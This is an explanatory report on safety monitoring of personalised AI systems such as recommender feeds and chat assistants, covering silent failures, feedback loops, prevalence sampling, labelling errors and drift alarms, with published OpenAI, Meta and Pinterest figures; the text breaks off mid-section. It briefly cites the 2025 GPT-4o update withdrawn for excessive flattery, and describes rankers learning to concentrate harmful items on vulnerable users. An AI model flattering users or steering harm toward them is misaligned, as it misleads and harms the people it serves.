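# Safety monitoring of personalised AI systems that serve more than a billion people

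## How these systems work and why their failures are hard to see

Safety monitoring of a personalised AI system means finding out, while the system runs, whether it is harming its users, and tracing any harm to something the operator can change. Most of the systems covered here are recommender systems, which select and order items (videos, posts, products, adverts) for each user based on predictions about that user. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini write answers instead, but they also adapt to the user. ChatGPT and Gemini now have about a billion users each.

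Operators can tell when a service is down because servers stop answering and error counts jump. Personalised systems can also have *silent failures*, in which the service keeps running normally but its choices become wrong or harmful. Instagram's engineers ran into this problem as their collection of prediction models grew past 1,000. According to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025), they had no consistent definition of prediction quality, and quality issues "went unnoticed". The usual measure of a service's health, the share of requests that get a response, was little help. In Meta's example, a golf fan with no interest in cooking opens the app and gets cooking posts, but the request still counts as a success by that measure.

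### One request through a feed

Explore is the part of Instagram where people look for posts from accounts they do not follow. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) explains how it works, stage by stage. Details will have changed since, but the 2025 description has the same funnel of stages.

When someone opens the page, there are billions of posts to choose from, and scoring them all with the best model would take far too long. The first stage, retrieval, therefore uses faster methods to gather a few thousand candidates from several sources in parallel. Some sources follow simple rules, such as fetching whatever is popular locally. Another uses a pair of neural networks, one of which turns the user into a list of numbers while the other does the same for each post. Training moves a user's list close to the lists of posts that the user responded to, so the system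 can find candidates by looking for posts whose lists are close to the user's. A further source looks for posts similar to those the user has liked, saved or shared.

The system then ranks the posts in two passes. First, a light model cuts the thousands of posts to about 100. Meta trained it to predict which posts the heavier second model would rank near the top, so it can reproduce that model's mistakes. The heavier model then estimates the probability of several responses to each remaining post, such as a click, a like or a request to see less. A formula that Meta calls the value model combines these probabilities into a single score. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results for welcome responses and subtracts those for unwelcome ones.

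The weights are settings that engineers tune, and Explore has hundreds of such settings. Changing one can change which post ranks first. In an invented example, a click has a weight of 1, a like has a weight of 5, and a request to see less has a weight of 20, which is subtracted. Post A has probabilities of 0.40, 0.02 and 0.01 for these actions, so it scores 0.40 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.30. Post B, with probabilities of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.001, scores 0.38 and ranks first. If someone types 2 instead of 20, A rises to 0.48 and B only to about 0.40. The post that people are more likely to click, but also more likely to ask to see less of, now ranks first, and no server reports an error.

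The last stage before display applies rules to the ranked list. It removes posts that safety classifiers have scored as potentially harmful, or moves them further down, and it spaces out posts by the same author. The classifiers miss some harmful posts and catch some harmless ones. Separate systems handle adverts. In the published code for X's main feed, one module positions adverts and tracks whether they appear near sensitive content. The models that rank adverts have become very large. Meta (2026) describes one, in use on Instagram since late 2025, that is designed to scale to around a trillion parameters, the size of a large language model.

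The user then scrolls, watches or leaves, and the system logs it. *OneMall* (2026) explains that at the shopping service of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, each time an item is shown to a user, the features of both and what the user did become a training sample. Retraining follows soon after. In 2023, Explore's models could retrain every hour. Meta's engineers, writing on the conference site @Scale (2025), found that the numerical descriptions of items in late-stage ranking benefit from updates with no delay, while other parts of a model tolerate delays of tens of minutes. A system will therefore have changed slightly within a day of being tested.

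Some operators are now merging the stages into a single model. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports that one model at Yandex Music replaced more than 15 candidate generators and their rankers, and that active users rose by 1.41% in a live experiment. Tencent is working towards the same goal with a family of models that serves hundreds of millions of people, although *TGR* (2026) reports that one branch still scores items one by one. Using a single model reduces the information lost between stages, but it also gives engineers fewer points at which to inspect a half-finished list and find where a bad item came in.

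Logging and retraining complete a *feedback loop*, in which a system's choices shape users' behaviour and that behaviour then trains or steers the system. Suppose a woman likes cooking and cycling equally and clicks on half of whatever appears. Her feed starts with five posts on each, and by chance she clicks three on cooking and two on cycling. A retrieval source that looks for posts similar to her past clicks then returns six on cooking for every four on cycling. She again clicks half of each, three and two, so her history shows a steady preference that she does not have. Nothing in this cycle restores the even split. A ranker that learns the rate of clicks per showing is less prone to this error, since three out of six and two out of four are the same rate, but it still gets no data on posts she never saw.

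### The same cycle in an assistant

A chat assistant handles a question in similar steps. The software combines the user's message with the conversation so far and, if the user has memory switched on, notes saved from earlier conversations. The model uses all of this to write an answer, which safety classifiers may block before it appears. The operator can log what the user does next, such as pressing thumbs up or asking for another attempt.

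Memory creates a feedback loop for one user, sometimes within a day. If the assistant saves a note that a user dislikes caveats, its later answers will include fewer of them. She may have meant only that one conversation, but if she doesn't object, nothing prompts a correction. Training creates a slower loop that affects everyone. Developers use ratings from many users, along with other data, to adjust which answers the model tends to give, then release the new version to all users, including those who never rated anything. If users reward agreement, the model will agree more, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for excessive flattery.

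Assistants are harder to monitor than feeds partly because a harmful answer may appear in only one person's conversation, in words the model never produces again. In a feed, thousands of people may see the same harmful video, and an operator who finds it can remove it for all of them.

ChatGPT also contains an ordinary recommender system. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) explains that the software behind ChatGPT's adverts uses the current conversation and, depending on the user's country and settings, context from their wider use of ChatGPT. OpenAI says that advertising does not influence the answers.

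### Rare faults among a billion users

The same announcement, of 31 August 2026, gives ChatGPT more than 1 billion weekly active users, up from the 900 million that CTV News reported in late February. Google's chief executive said in October that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), which does not specify the period. The feeds have more users. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported that an average of 3.64 billion people a day use Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp. Some of them only send messages, so fewer scroll a ranked feed, but Facebook and Instagram each have more than 3 billion monthly users, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta still has the widest social media reach*. TikTok passed 2 billion monthly users in the first quarter of 2026, according to an estimate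 by the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported in CnTechPost's *TikTok monthly active users top 2 billion for first time in Q1* (2026). YouTube's *From the CEO* (2026) gives no audience figure more exact than "billions of viewers", but reports 200 billion views a day for its short videos, Shorts.

Suppose a service has 1 billion users and makes 100 decisions per user per day, where a decision means placing one item or giving one answer. That is 100 billion decisions a day. If one in a million is harmful, the service does harm 100,000 times a day, or 36.5 million times a year. A hundred decisions is realistic for short video. *PROMISE* (2026) reports that Kuaishou has more than 400 million daily users and about 50 billion interactions a day, or roughly 125 per user. At the same rate of harm, 200,000 YouTube Shorts views a day would be affected.

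The fault would hardly show on the operator's dashboard. Suppose people click on 5% of the items they see, and the fault is so bad that nobody clicks on an affected item. The click rate falls from 5% to 4.999995%, a change of 0.000005 percentage points. Chance alone moves a rate measured over 100 billion independent decisions by about 0.00007 points (the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 10¹¹), roughly fourteen times as much. Real traffic varies far more than that because of weekends, school holidays and football matches.

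Users would not see a pattern either. If the harms were spread evenly, each person would experience one about every 27 years. But the same 100,000 harms could fall on just 1,000 people, with all 100 of each person's daily decisions wrong, and the average would be the same.

Reassuring statements about averages therefore deserve some caution. OpenAI wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong" throughout the advertising rollout. It gave no numbers, but the system could serve a large group of people badly even if the numbers were excellent.

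### Why ordinary checks fall short

Programmers normally test software by comparing its output with the right output. If a payroll program pays the wrong sum, anyone with the contract can work out the correct one. A personalised feed has no right output to compare against, because sensible people would disagree about which videos a particular person ought to see. Feeds are also meant to differ between users, so a difference between two people's feeds doesn't show that anything is wrong. Operators can measure how people respond, but the response is ambiguous. Someone may watch a video to the end because it interests them, or because it is upsetting and hard to turn away from.

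Pre-release tests on past data are of limited use. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026), which describes a diagnostic system built at Disney, cites earlier work at Netflix in which large improvements in such offline tests brought no gain with live users.

Users are badly placed to notice these failures because each sees only their own feed. If an advertising system never shows a woman an ad for a well-paid job, she cannot complain, because she has no way of knowing that other people saw it. Someone whose recommendations have slowly turned gloomy may well attribute the change to the news or to her own taste. Complaints are useful for finding visibly harmful content, but much less useful for finding what the system didn't show.

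Delay also makes failures hard to see. Clicks are recorded within seconds and used in the next round of training almost immediately. A debt or a worsening eating disorder takes weeks to show, usually in places where the operator keeps no log. By then the models have changed many times, and no single decision stands out as the cause. Veiga reports that in August 2026 Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. A settlement is not a finding of fact, but the dispute was about effects that click rates don't measure.

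Averages can also hide harm concentrated in one *slice*, a part of the traffic or population defined by shared features, such as one language on one type of phone. Suppose 2% of recommendations are normally poor, and the share jumps to 40% in a slice with a thousandth of the traffic. The overall figure rises only from 2% to 2.038%. Even when a fault is big enough to move the average, the average gives little indication of where the fault is. Kim and colleagues describe an engineer who sees that a standard score of ranking quality has dropped. The cause could be promotions for horror films on children's profiles, reruns shown to sports fans, or a bug that repeats titles across the homepage, and the score would be the same in each case. More worryingly, they point out that the score can also rise while some recommendations become egregiously bad.

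### Five kinds of failure

Faults differ in how they begin and in what an investigator has to compare to see them. One kind is a *sudden defect*. For example, a programmer might rename a field in the log one afternoon, causing the training software to treat "see less" as "like". Within hours, people are getting more of what they rejected. Comparing that evening's data with that morning's will expose the fault if it affects enough people. Correcting the code does not remove the afternoon's wrong records from the training data.

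That comparison misses *gradual drift*, a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or users that makes its earlier tests less valid. Imagine a filter that catches 90% of fraudulent adverts when it goes live. The fraudsters alter their wording a little every week, and after six months it catches 45%. The loss is about a quarter of a percentage point a day, so no day looks noticeably worse than the one before. Only a comparison with the filter's first weeks would show the full decline, and someone would have to keep checking by hand which adverts are fraudulent, because the filter's own records don't show which ones it missed.

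A *fault confined to one slice* may be severe and permanent without changing any headline figure. For example, an app update might stop sending the user's age from one old model of phone, and the advertising system might treat a missing age as adult. Teenagers with that phone would start to see gambling adverts, while everybody else's adverts stayed the same. An analyst who split the figures by phone model and age would find the problem in minutes, but there are a great many ways to split the traffic of a billion people, and somebody has to think of this one. In this example the problem is harder to find than usual because the age is missing.

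*Harm by cumulative exposure* results from the whole sequence of items a user has been shown, even though each decision to show an item can pass inspection. Suppose a girl recovering from an eating disorder watches one video about low-calorie lunches. Three weeks later, 300 of the last 2,000 videos in her feed have been about losing weight. A reviewer who looked at any one of the 300 would see an ordinary recipe or exercise routine and approve it, which would be the right decision for most viewers. The harm comes from repeating the theme to this viewer, so reviewers need to examine the history of what she has been shown.

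In the last kind of failure, *a wrong objective pursued well*, the system works as designed. For example, a shopping app ranks products by expected sales. Its model learns to recognise people who buy on impulse late at night, and the app offers them payment by instalments at one in the morning. The predictions are accurate, sales go up, and every internal measure improves because the measures are based on the same objective as the model. Going back to last month's version would not help much, since it pursued the same objective less effectively. To notice the harm, the operator would need information beyond sales figures, such as missed payments or what customers say about their purchases a month later.

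## Estimating how often harm occurs

An operator that knows what kind of harm to look for can estimate how often it occurs without waiting for complaints. Its staff can check a random sample of what users saw over a given period and work out what share was harmful. That share is the *prevalence* of the harm. Facebook (2019) compared prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

The estimated rate of harm depends on what the operator counts. A video posted once and watched by a million people is one item but a million views. Meta counts views because it considers a post that nobody saw to have done little damage. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the measure assumes harm is proportional to views. Operators of chat assistants can count messages or users instead, and the two can give very different rates for the same week.

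### Drawing and labelling a random sample

Suppose an operator wants to know what share of its active users showed signs of a mental health crisis last week. It picks *n* of those users at random, each with the same chance of selection. Reviewers read their conversations and label each user yes or no against a written definition. If *k* users are labelled yes, the estimated rate is *p* = *k* ÷ *n*.

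Another random sample would have given a slightly different answer. The usual formula for the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The 1.96 makes this a 95% margin. If the operator repeated the whole exercise many times, the range from *p* − margin to *p* + margin would contain the true rate about 95 times in 100.

If the true rate is 0.07%, a sample of 10,000 users would contain about seven cases. The margin of error would be 0.052 percentage points, giving a range of 0.018% to 0.122%. On a service with a billion users, that is between about 180,000 and 1.2 million people.

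To know the rate to within a tenth of its value, the operator needs a margin of 0.007 points. Rearranging the formula gives the sample size:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ margin² = 3.84 × 0.0007 × 0.9993 ÷ 0.00007² ≈ 548,000

For rare harms, the relative precision of an estimate depends on how many cases the sample contains. About 384 cases give a margin of error of a tenth of the estimate, and 96 give a margin of a fifth. For a harm that affects one view in a million, finding 384 cases would require labelling about 384 million views.

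The required sample size hardly depends on the number of users. A sample of 548,000 works about as well for a billion users as for 100 million. However, an operator that wants separate figures for each country or language needs a separate sample for each one. At an optimistic 30 seconds per label, one person would need about two and a half years to label 548,000 items, and more than a century to label samples of that size for fifty countries.

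### When the sample contains no harm

If reviewers find no cases of harm, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. The operator can instead calculate the highest true rate, *p*, that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none in a random sample of *n*. That chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and it equals 5% when *p* is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

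If no harm is found in 10,000 labelled cases, the rate is probably below 0.03%, which still allows for up to 300,000 affected people among a billion. Showing that a harm affects fewer than one person in a million requires three million labelled cases with no harm found.

Meta publishes upper limits on how often people view its rarest violations. For the last quarter of 2021, it estimated that terrorist propaganda made up no more than 0.05% of views on Facebook. A sample of 6,000 views with no violations would support the same limit. Out of 100 billion views, 0.05% would be 50 million views of terrorist propaganda. Meta also warns that the limits can move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change, so readers might never learn that the true rate had doubled from 0.01% to 0.02%.

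### Sampling more where harm is likely

Most operators already have classifiers that score items for risk, and they can use the scores to find harmful cases with fewer labels. For example, a classifier might mark 1% of views as suspicious, and that 1% might contain 90% of all harmful views. If 0.07% of all views are harmful, then 6.3% of the suspicious views are harmful, compared with 0.007% of the rest.

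The operator draws 10,000 views from each group. Reviewers find 630 harmful views among the suspicious ones and, say, one among the others. The raw rate of 631 in 20,000, or 3.2%, is far too high because the operator deliberately oversampled suspicious views. To correct for that, it weights each group by its real share of traffic:

0.01 × 6.3% + 0.99 × 0.01% = 0.073%

With the true rates in the formula, the weighted design has a margin of error of about 0.017 percentage points. A random sample of 20,000 views would have a margin of 0.037 points, and random sampling would need about 93,000 labels to match the weighted design.

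*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer version that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. Each item has its own chance of selection, rather than being placed in one of two groups. That chance is proportional to the item's views that day multiplied by its risk score. After labelling, the software divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, so an item that was ten times as likely to be selected counts for a tenth as much per view.

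Across three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size drawn by views alone. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each area, which is typically enough to detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in the usual rate. The same daily sample gives rates by country, age of content or part of the app, though with wider margins of error.

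Relying too heavily on the risk scores when sampling makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power before using it, so nearly all the sampled items were high-scoring. Violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the margin of error was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated every estimate.

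The problem is more serious when the classifier misses a whole type of harm. Suppose people start promoting self-harm in slang that is newer than the classifier's training data, and these posts make up 0.01% of views. All of those views fall into the unsuspicious group in the example above. A sample of 10,000 views from that group will contain one of them on average, but more than a third of the time it will contain none. The operator then reports a rate that is too low, with a misleadingly narrow margin of error. If the sample contains two, the estimate rises by 0.02 percentage points, because each view from that group counts 99 times as much as one from the suspicious group.

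These errors cancel out over many samples, provided every view has some chance of selection. An operator that samples only what its classifier flags will never see new slang that the classifier misses. Pinterest therefore gives every item a minimum weight and unscored items the day's median score. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a classifier that had badly deteriorated, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the range around it widened by 63%.

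Weighting schemes cannot help estimate how often a harm occurs if nobody has thought to label it. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI failed to see how many disturbing conversations were taking place. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or distress.

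### Mistakes in the labels

All of this assumes that reviewers label every case correctly. Let *r* be their recall, the share of harmful cases that they label as harmful, and let *f* be the share of harmless cases that they wrongly label as harmful. The rate they measure is then:

measured rate = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

When a harm is rare, nearly every case is harmless, so even a tiny false-positive rate *f* can produce most of the reported cases. With a true rate of 0.07%, a recall of 90% and an *f* of 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.063% + 0.100% = 0.163%, more than twice the true rate. Most of the cases the reviewers flag in this example are harmless, even though they judge 999 of every 1,000 harmless cases correctly.

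The formula also works backwards. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*p* = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

The correction is only as accurate as the operator's estimate of *f*. If the operator believes *f* is 0.05% when it is 0.1%, the corrected rate comes out at 0.126%, still nearly double the true rate of harm. Measuring such a small error rate requires a large number of harmless cases with carefully checked labels.

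Pinterest reports the uncorrected rate as long as *f* is small compared with it. Because false positives inflate the measured rate of rare harms, its staff treat a sudden rise as suspect until they have relabelled the same sample and experts have checked the cases that contributed most. Dobi and colleagues found that in many policy areas, daily changes come less from sampling error than from labelling decisions and shifts in the mix of topics, so adding labels alone doesn't make the rate more trustworthy in those areas. Pinterest cut its costs more than tenfold by using language models for most of the labelling, but *f* may also change whenever it switches models.

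### Running a detector over a billion people

A prevalence estimate gives an operator the number of people in trouble, but to identify them the operator has to run a detector on every user. For example, a service might have 1 billion users, of whom 0.07% are in crisis, and a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
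| In crisis | 630,000 | 70,000 | 700,000 |
| Not in crisis | 9,993,000 | 989,307,000 | 999,300,000 |
| Total | 10,623,000 | 989,377,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The detector flags about 10.6 million people, but only 630,000 of them are true cases, which gives it a *precision* of about 6%. An operator that treated the share of people flagged as the prevalence would report 1.06%, fifteen times the real rate.

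Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to 86% if recall stayed at 90%. But the easy way to do that is to flag only the most obvious cases, which lowers recall. OpenAI says in a footnote to its own estimates that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

Whether 6% is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Showing a helpline number to ten million people who don't need it is a minor nuisance, but sending the police to their homes would be a disaster. An operator could also have people review the flagged conversations, but at five minutes each, reviewing all 10.6 million would take about 885,000 hours.

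The detector's precision is much easier to estimate than its recall. A random sample of 1,000 flagged users would contain about 59 true cases, enough for a rough estimate of precision. To estimate recall, the operator must also look for missed cases among the unflagged users, where only about one user in 14,000 is a true case. Finding a hundred of them would require labelling about 1.4 million users.

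### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

OpenAI published figures of this kind in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The head counts below come from Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, which applied OpenAI's rates to the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
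|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so adding the rows together would overstate the total. The rates for users are higher than those for messages because one message is enough to count a user, and most of that user's other messages may be about something else. For psychosis and mania, the ratio of the two rates implies that an affected user sends, on average, one such message for every seven messages that a typical user sends in a week. This calculation doesn't work for the suicide row because the user rate covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

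OpenAI called the figures its best current estimates and warned that they might "change materially" as its definitions and methods developed. It also said that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the result when events are this rare. For example, by the arithmetic above, if OpenAI's labelling had a recall of 90% and wrongly marked 0.03% of healthy users, a measured 0.07% would correspond to a true rate of about 0.044%. The announcement gives no sample size, margin of error or error rate for the labels, so outsiders cannot correct the figures themselves.

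OpenAI published one measure of human disagreement. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' responses to serious mental health situations, and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. This can't serve as an error rate for the prevalence figures, because the reviewers were judging the quality of ChatGPT's answers rather than which users were in crisis. It does suggest that the next step, judging whether a distressed user got a harmful answer, would be hard to do consistently.

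For safety monitoring, the most important step is estimating how many people ChatGPT harmed. The published rates instead count people who showed signs of distress, many of whom would have been distressed without ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that a model update had reduced responses to such distress that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, but it did not give the rate in ordinary traffic before or after the update. In deliberately difficult test conversations, 91% of the new model's answers on self-harm and suicide met the standard, though OpenAI cautioned that error rates on those tests do not represent normal use.

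Platformer hoped for updated data within six months to a year. At the October 2025 rates, ChatGPT's billion weekly users would now include 700,000 people showing possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.5 million in each of the other two groups. There is no good reason to assume the rates have stayed the same, because the number of users has grown and OpenAI has kept changing how ChatGPT handles these conversations. Most recently, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates for cases where the risk emerges gradually.

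### Meta's figures for Facebook and Instagram

Meta has a much longer public record, going back to 2018. Its reviewers look at the whole post behind each sampled view, even if the user saw only part of it. For some violations, Meta samples more heavily where it expects to find more of them, such as in Groups. The measurement covers the parts of the apps that account for more than 90% of views, but not private conversations on Messenger or Instagram Direct.

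In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), results for the first half of 2026 were steady in most areas. Nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models that found violations its earlier systems had missed. Violent and graphic content rose by about a third on Facebook, from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, and by about half on Instagram, from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%. Meta attributes the rise to "real world events".

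Some earlier changes came from the measurement itself. In the third quarter of 2025, measured nudity and violent content rose on both Facebook and Instagram, as did bullying and harassment on Facebook. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes this "largely" to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the same explanation for the following quarter, when nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Measurement had also raised the figure for violent content on Facebook once before, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) states that this increase did not mean there was more violating content on the platform.

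The explanation is plausible because better-trained reviewers recognise more violations, which raises *r* in the formula above. But Meta had also relaxed its rules and enforcement in January 2025, and Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that violent content and harassment both rose on Facebook in the first figures after that. When another rise appears two quarters later, readers can't tell how much of it comes from the training. Meta could settle this by having the retrained reviewers relabel a sample from before their retraining and publishing both results. Pinterest similarly relabels old samples from time to time to keep its series comparable. None of Meta's three announcements includes such a comparison.

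The uncertainty accumulates over the years. Meta's estimate for violent and graphic content on Facebook was 0.03–0.04% of views at the end of 2021, about a sixth of the latest figure. Some of the difference may be a real increase in such content, and some must come from the changes in labelling, but nobody can tell from the published figures how much each contributed.

Meta once paid an outside accounting firm, EY, to assess its figures for the last quarter of 2021. EY's opinion, dated May 2022, appears in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting*. EY concluded that Meta had suitably designed its internal controls and had calculated the figures fairly by Meta's own stated criteria. It gave no opinion on whether reviewers had labelled the content correctly, which was later doubted. It also noted that different but equally acceptable measurement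 techniques can produce "materially different" results. According to Meta, at least two people reviewed every sample at that time, and a third settled disagreements. The 2025 description of the method says only that Meta "may" use two.

#### How often removals are correct

Prevalence describes the violations that Meta failed to prevent. Since 2025 Meta has also published the precision of its enforcement, which is the share of its removals and other actions that were correct. According to Meta's *Precision*, reviewers relabel a random sample of the content that Meta acted on. Precision was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. At the end of the first half of 2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake.

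Meta also expressed the 2025 result as a share of all content produced, saying it had wrongly removed less than 0.1%. Both statements can be true, because the second divides the same mistakes by everything people posted. With "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content in a quarter, 0.1% is at least 100 million pieces. Quarterly figures can also hide short failures. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for what Meta called "a very brief period", yet the company described its overall rate of mistakes as consistent.

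An operator can raise its precision by removing only the most blatant violations. Engadget reported that Meta took down less content after the January 2025 changes and said it had halved its mistakes. Precision alone would make such a change look like pure progress, so readers need to see prevalence alongside it.

#### The move to AI labelling

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. The overview of the next report, for the first half of 2026, does not say which samples AI labelled or whether the change affected any of the rates. Better training for human reviewers was enough on its own to change the figures, so switching to a different kind of labeller could easily change them too.

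AI labelling may also miss the same content that AI enforcement misses. Meta is using language models for both. If the models that remove nudity and the models that measure it fail to recognise the same images, those images will stay up while measured prevalence still falls. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from its enforcement models for this sort of reason, and sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. The reliability of Meta's next few trends will depend on how far it does the same.

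### How a stable average can hide concentrated harm

Even a perfectly labelled sample of views gives almost no information about how harm is distributed between people. Consider a service with a million users who each see 3,000 items a month. In January, 0.07% of those views are harmful. These 2.1 million views are spread evenly, so each user sees about two. By June the ranking system has learned to keep such items away from most people and to show them to the 10,000 who linger on them. Prevalence, the share of all views that are harmful, is still 0.07%, but each of those 10,000 people now sees 210 harmful items a month, or seven a day.

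Under Meta's assumption that harm is proportional to views, showing 210 violent videos to one person is as harmful as showing one to each of 210 people. That may be roughly right for some harms, but it is wrong when the harm comes from repetition, as in the earlier example of weight-loss videos shown to a girl recovering from an eating disorder.

An alternative is to count the users affected. Dobi and colleagues call this measure *user reach*, the share of daily users who saw at least one violating item, and leave a full treatment of it to future work. In the example, though, monthly reach would be misleading. If chance alone decided who saw harmful items in January, about 88% of users would see at least one. In June, only 1% would. The operator could report a large improvement while 10,000 people were seeing a hundred times as much harmful material as before.

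The operator needs to know how many users saw none, how many saw a few, and how many saw dozens. An ordinary sample of views can't show this, because it almost never includes the same person twice. Among 548,000 views drawn at random from a billion equally active users, only about 150 pairs would belong to the same person. The operator therefore has to sample users first and then label many views from each one. Labelling 3,000 views from each of 1,000 users takes three million labels, and in the June example only about ten of those users would be badly affected.

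Risk scores can reduce the work here too. The operator can sample more heavily from users whose histories contain many suspicious items, then reweight the results as before. But this method will again tend to overlook people whose harm the classifier does not recognise, including anyone harmed by a long run of posts that the rules allow.

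## Automatic alarms for changes in data and behaviour

Labelling a sample takes time, and reviewers can only label harms that somebody has already defined. Operators therefore also run automatic alarms, which compare the latest data with earlier data and alert an engineer to any changes. Alarms need no labels and cost so little that an operator can run thousands of them continuously. However, they detect change rather than harm. A harmless event such as a football final can set off dozens of alarms, while a feed that has recommended harmful videos at the same rate since its launch will set off none.

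### What operators watch

Many of the alarms monitor a model's *features*, which are the inputs it uses to make a prediction, such as the user's age or the number of cooking videos watched this week. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta's advertising models work. An operator may have hundreds of models with thousands of features each, and hundreds of separate data pipelines supply them. For each feature, software can record how often the value is missing, how many different values occur and how those values are distributed.

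Operators also compare live features with the training data. If watch time is in seconds in the training data but the live service has always sent it in minutes, neither set of numbers changes over time, so only a comparison between the two will reveal the fault.

On the output side, operators watch the spread of the model's scores and its *calibration*, which Vishnampet and colleagues define as the expected number of clicks or other responses divided by the actual number. If a model predicts 5 million clicks in an hour and users make 4 million, the ratio is 1.25, and operators should investigate.

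They need to do so quickly because the feedback loop spreads the damage. A corrupted feature makes the model overrate some items, so the feed shows them more often and users ignore them. Those responses enter the training data along with the items' other, healthy features. The next version of the model then learns incorrect associations for the healthy features too.

Calibration is a poor way to detect some safety faults. Vishnampet and colleagues found that completely losing a feature from the half less important for predicting clicks changed predictions by only 0.12% on average, and by 1% at most. But a user's age might add little to a click prediction and still be the only thing that keeps gambling adverts away from a 14-year-old.

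Operators can count how often users hide or report items and how often each safety filter acts. If a filter starts removing fewer posts, people may be uploading fewer bad ones, or the filter may have stopped working.

### Measuring a change in distribution

The population stability index (PSI) reduces a change in a feature's distribution to one number. The operator sorts the values into categories and compares each category's earlier share, *p*, with its current share, *q*:

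PSI = sum over all categories of (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q* ÷ *p*)

Suppose again that an app update stops some phones from sending the user's age.

| Age | Earlier share (*p*) | Current share (*q*) | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 13–17 | 10% | 8% | 0.004 |
| 18–34 | 40% | 36% | 0.004 |
| 35–54 | 30% | 27% | 0.003 |
| 55 and over | 15% | 14% | 0.001 |
| Missing | 5% | 15% | 0.110 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.122 |

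The index comes from banking, where lenders use it to check whether new borrowers resemble those whose data they used to build a credit model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) gives a 1994 book by Lewis as the index's earliest known source. Lewis treated values below 0.10 as stable, values from 0.10 to 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and higher values as a material change. The example would therefore prompt an investigation, and the last column shows where to start.

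These thresholds are not adjusted for sample size. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated an unchanged population with ten categories, the index exceeded 0.25 in about 24% of samples of 50. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran the index on unchanged census data for 30 simulated days, with a threshold of 0.2. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 12 days with batches of 150, and on almost none with batches above 200.

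Conversely, in a service with a billion users, the index can miss a real fault. If the faulty phones carry a thousandth of the traffic, the share of missing ages rises from 5.0% to 5.1% and the index is about 0.00002. That is hundreds of times what chance would produce in a sample of 100 million, but about a five-thousandth of Lewis's lower threshold. Splitting the data by phone would make the fault easier to detect, and a later section covers how to find such groups.

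No measure of the inputs alone can detect a change in what the inputs mean. If a harmless phrase becomes a code word for selling drugs, its frequency may stay the same while the right decision about it changes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) identifies this limitation and adds that some changes in the inputs don't harm a model's predictions.

### Adding up small deviations

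The simplest alarm for a single series of readings goes off when one reading is more than three standard deviations from its usual level. This three-sigma rule works well for large, sudden faults. For small shifts that last, engineers can use the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954:

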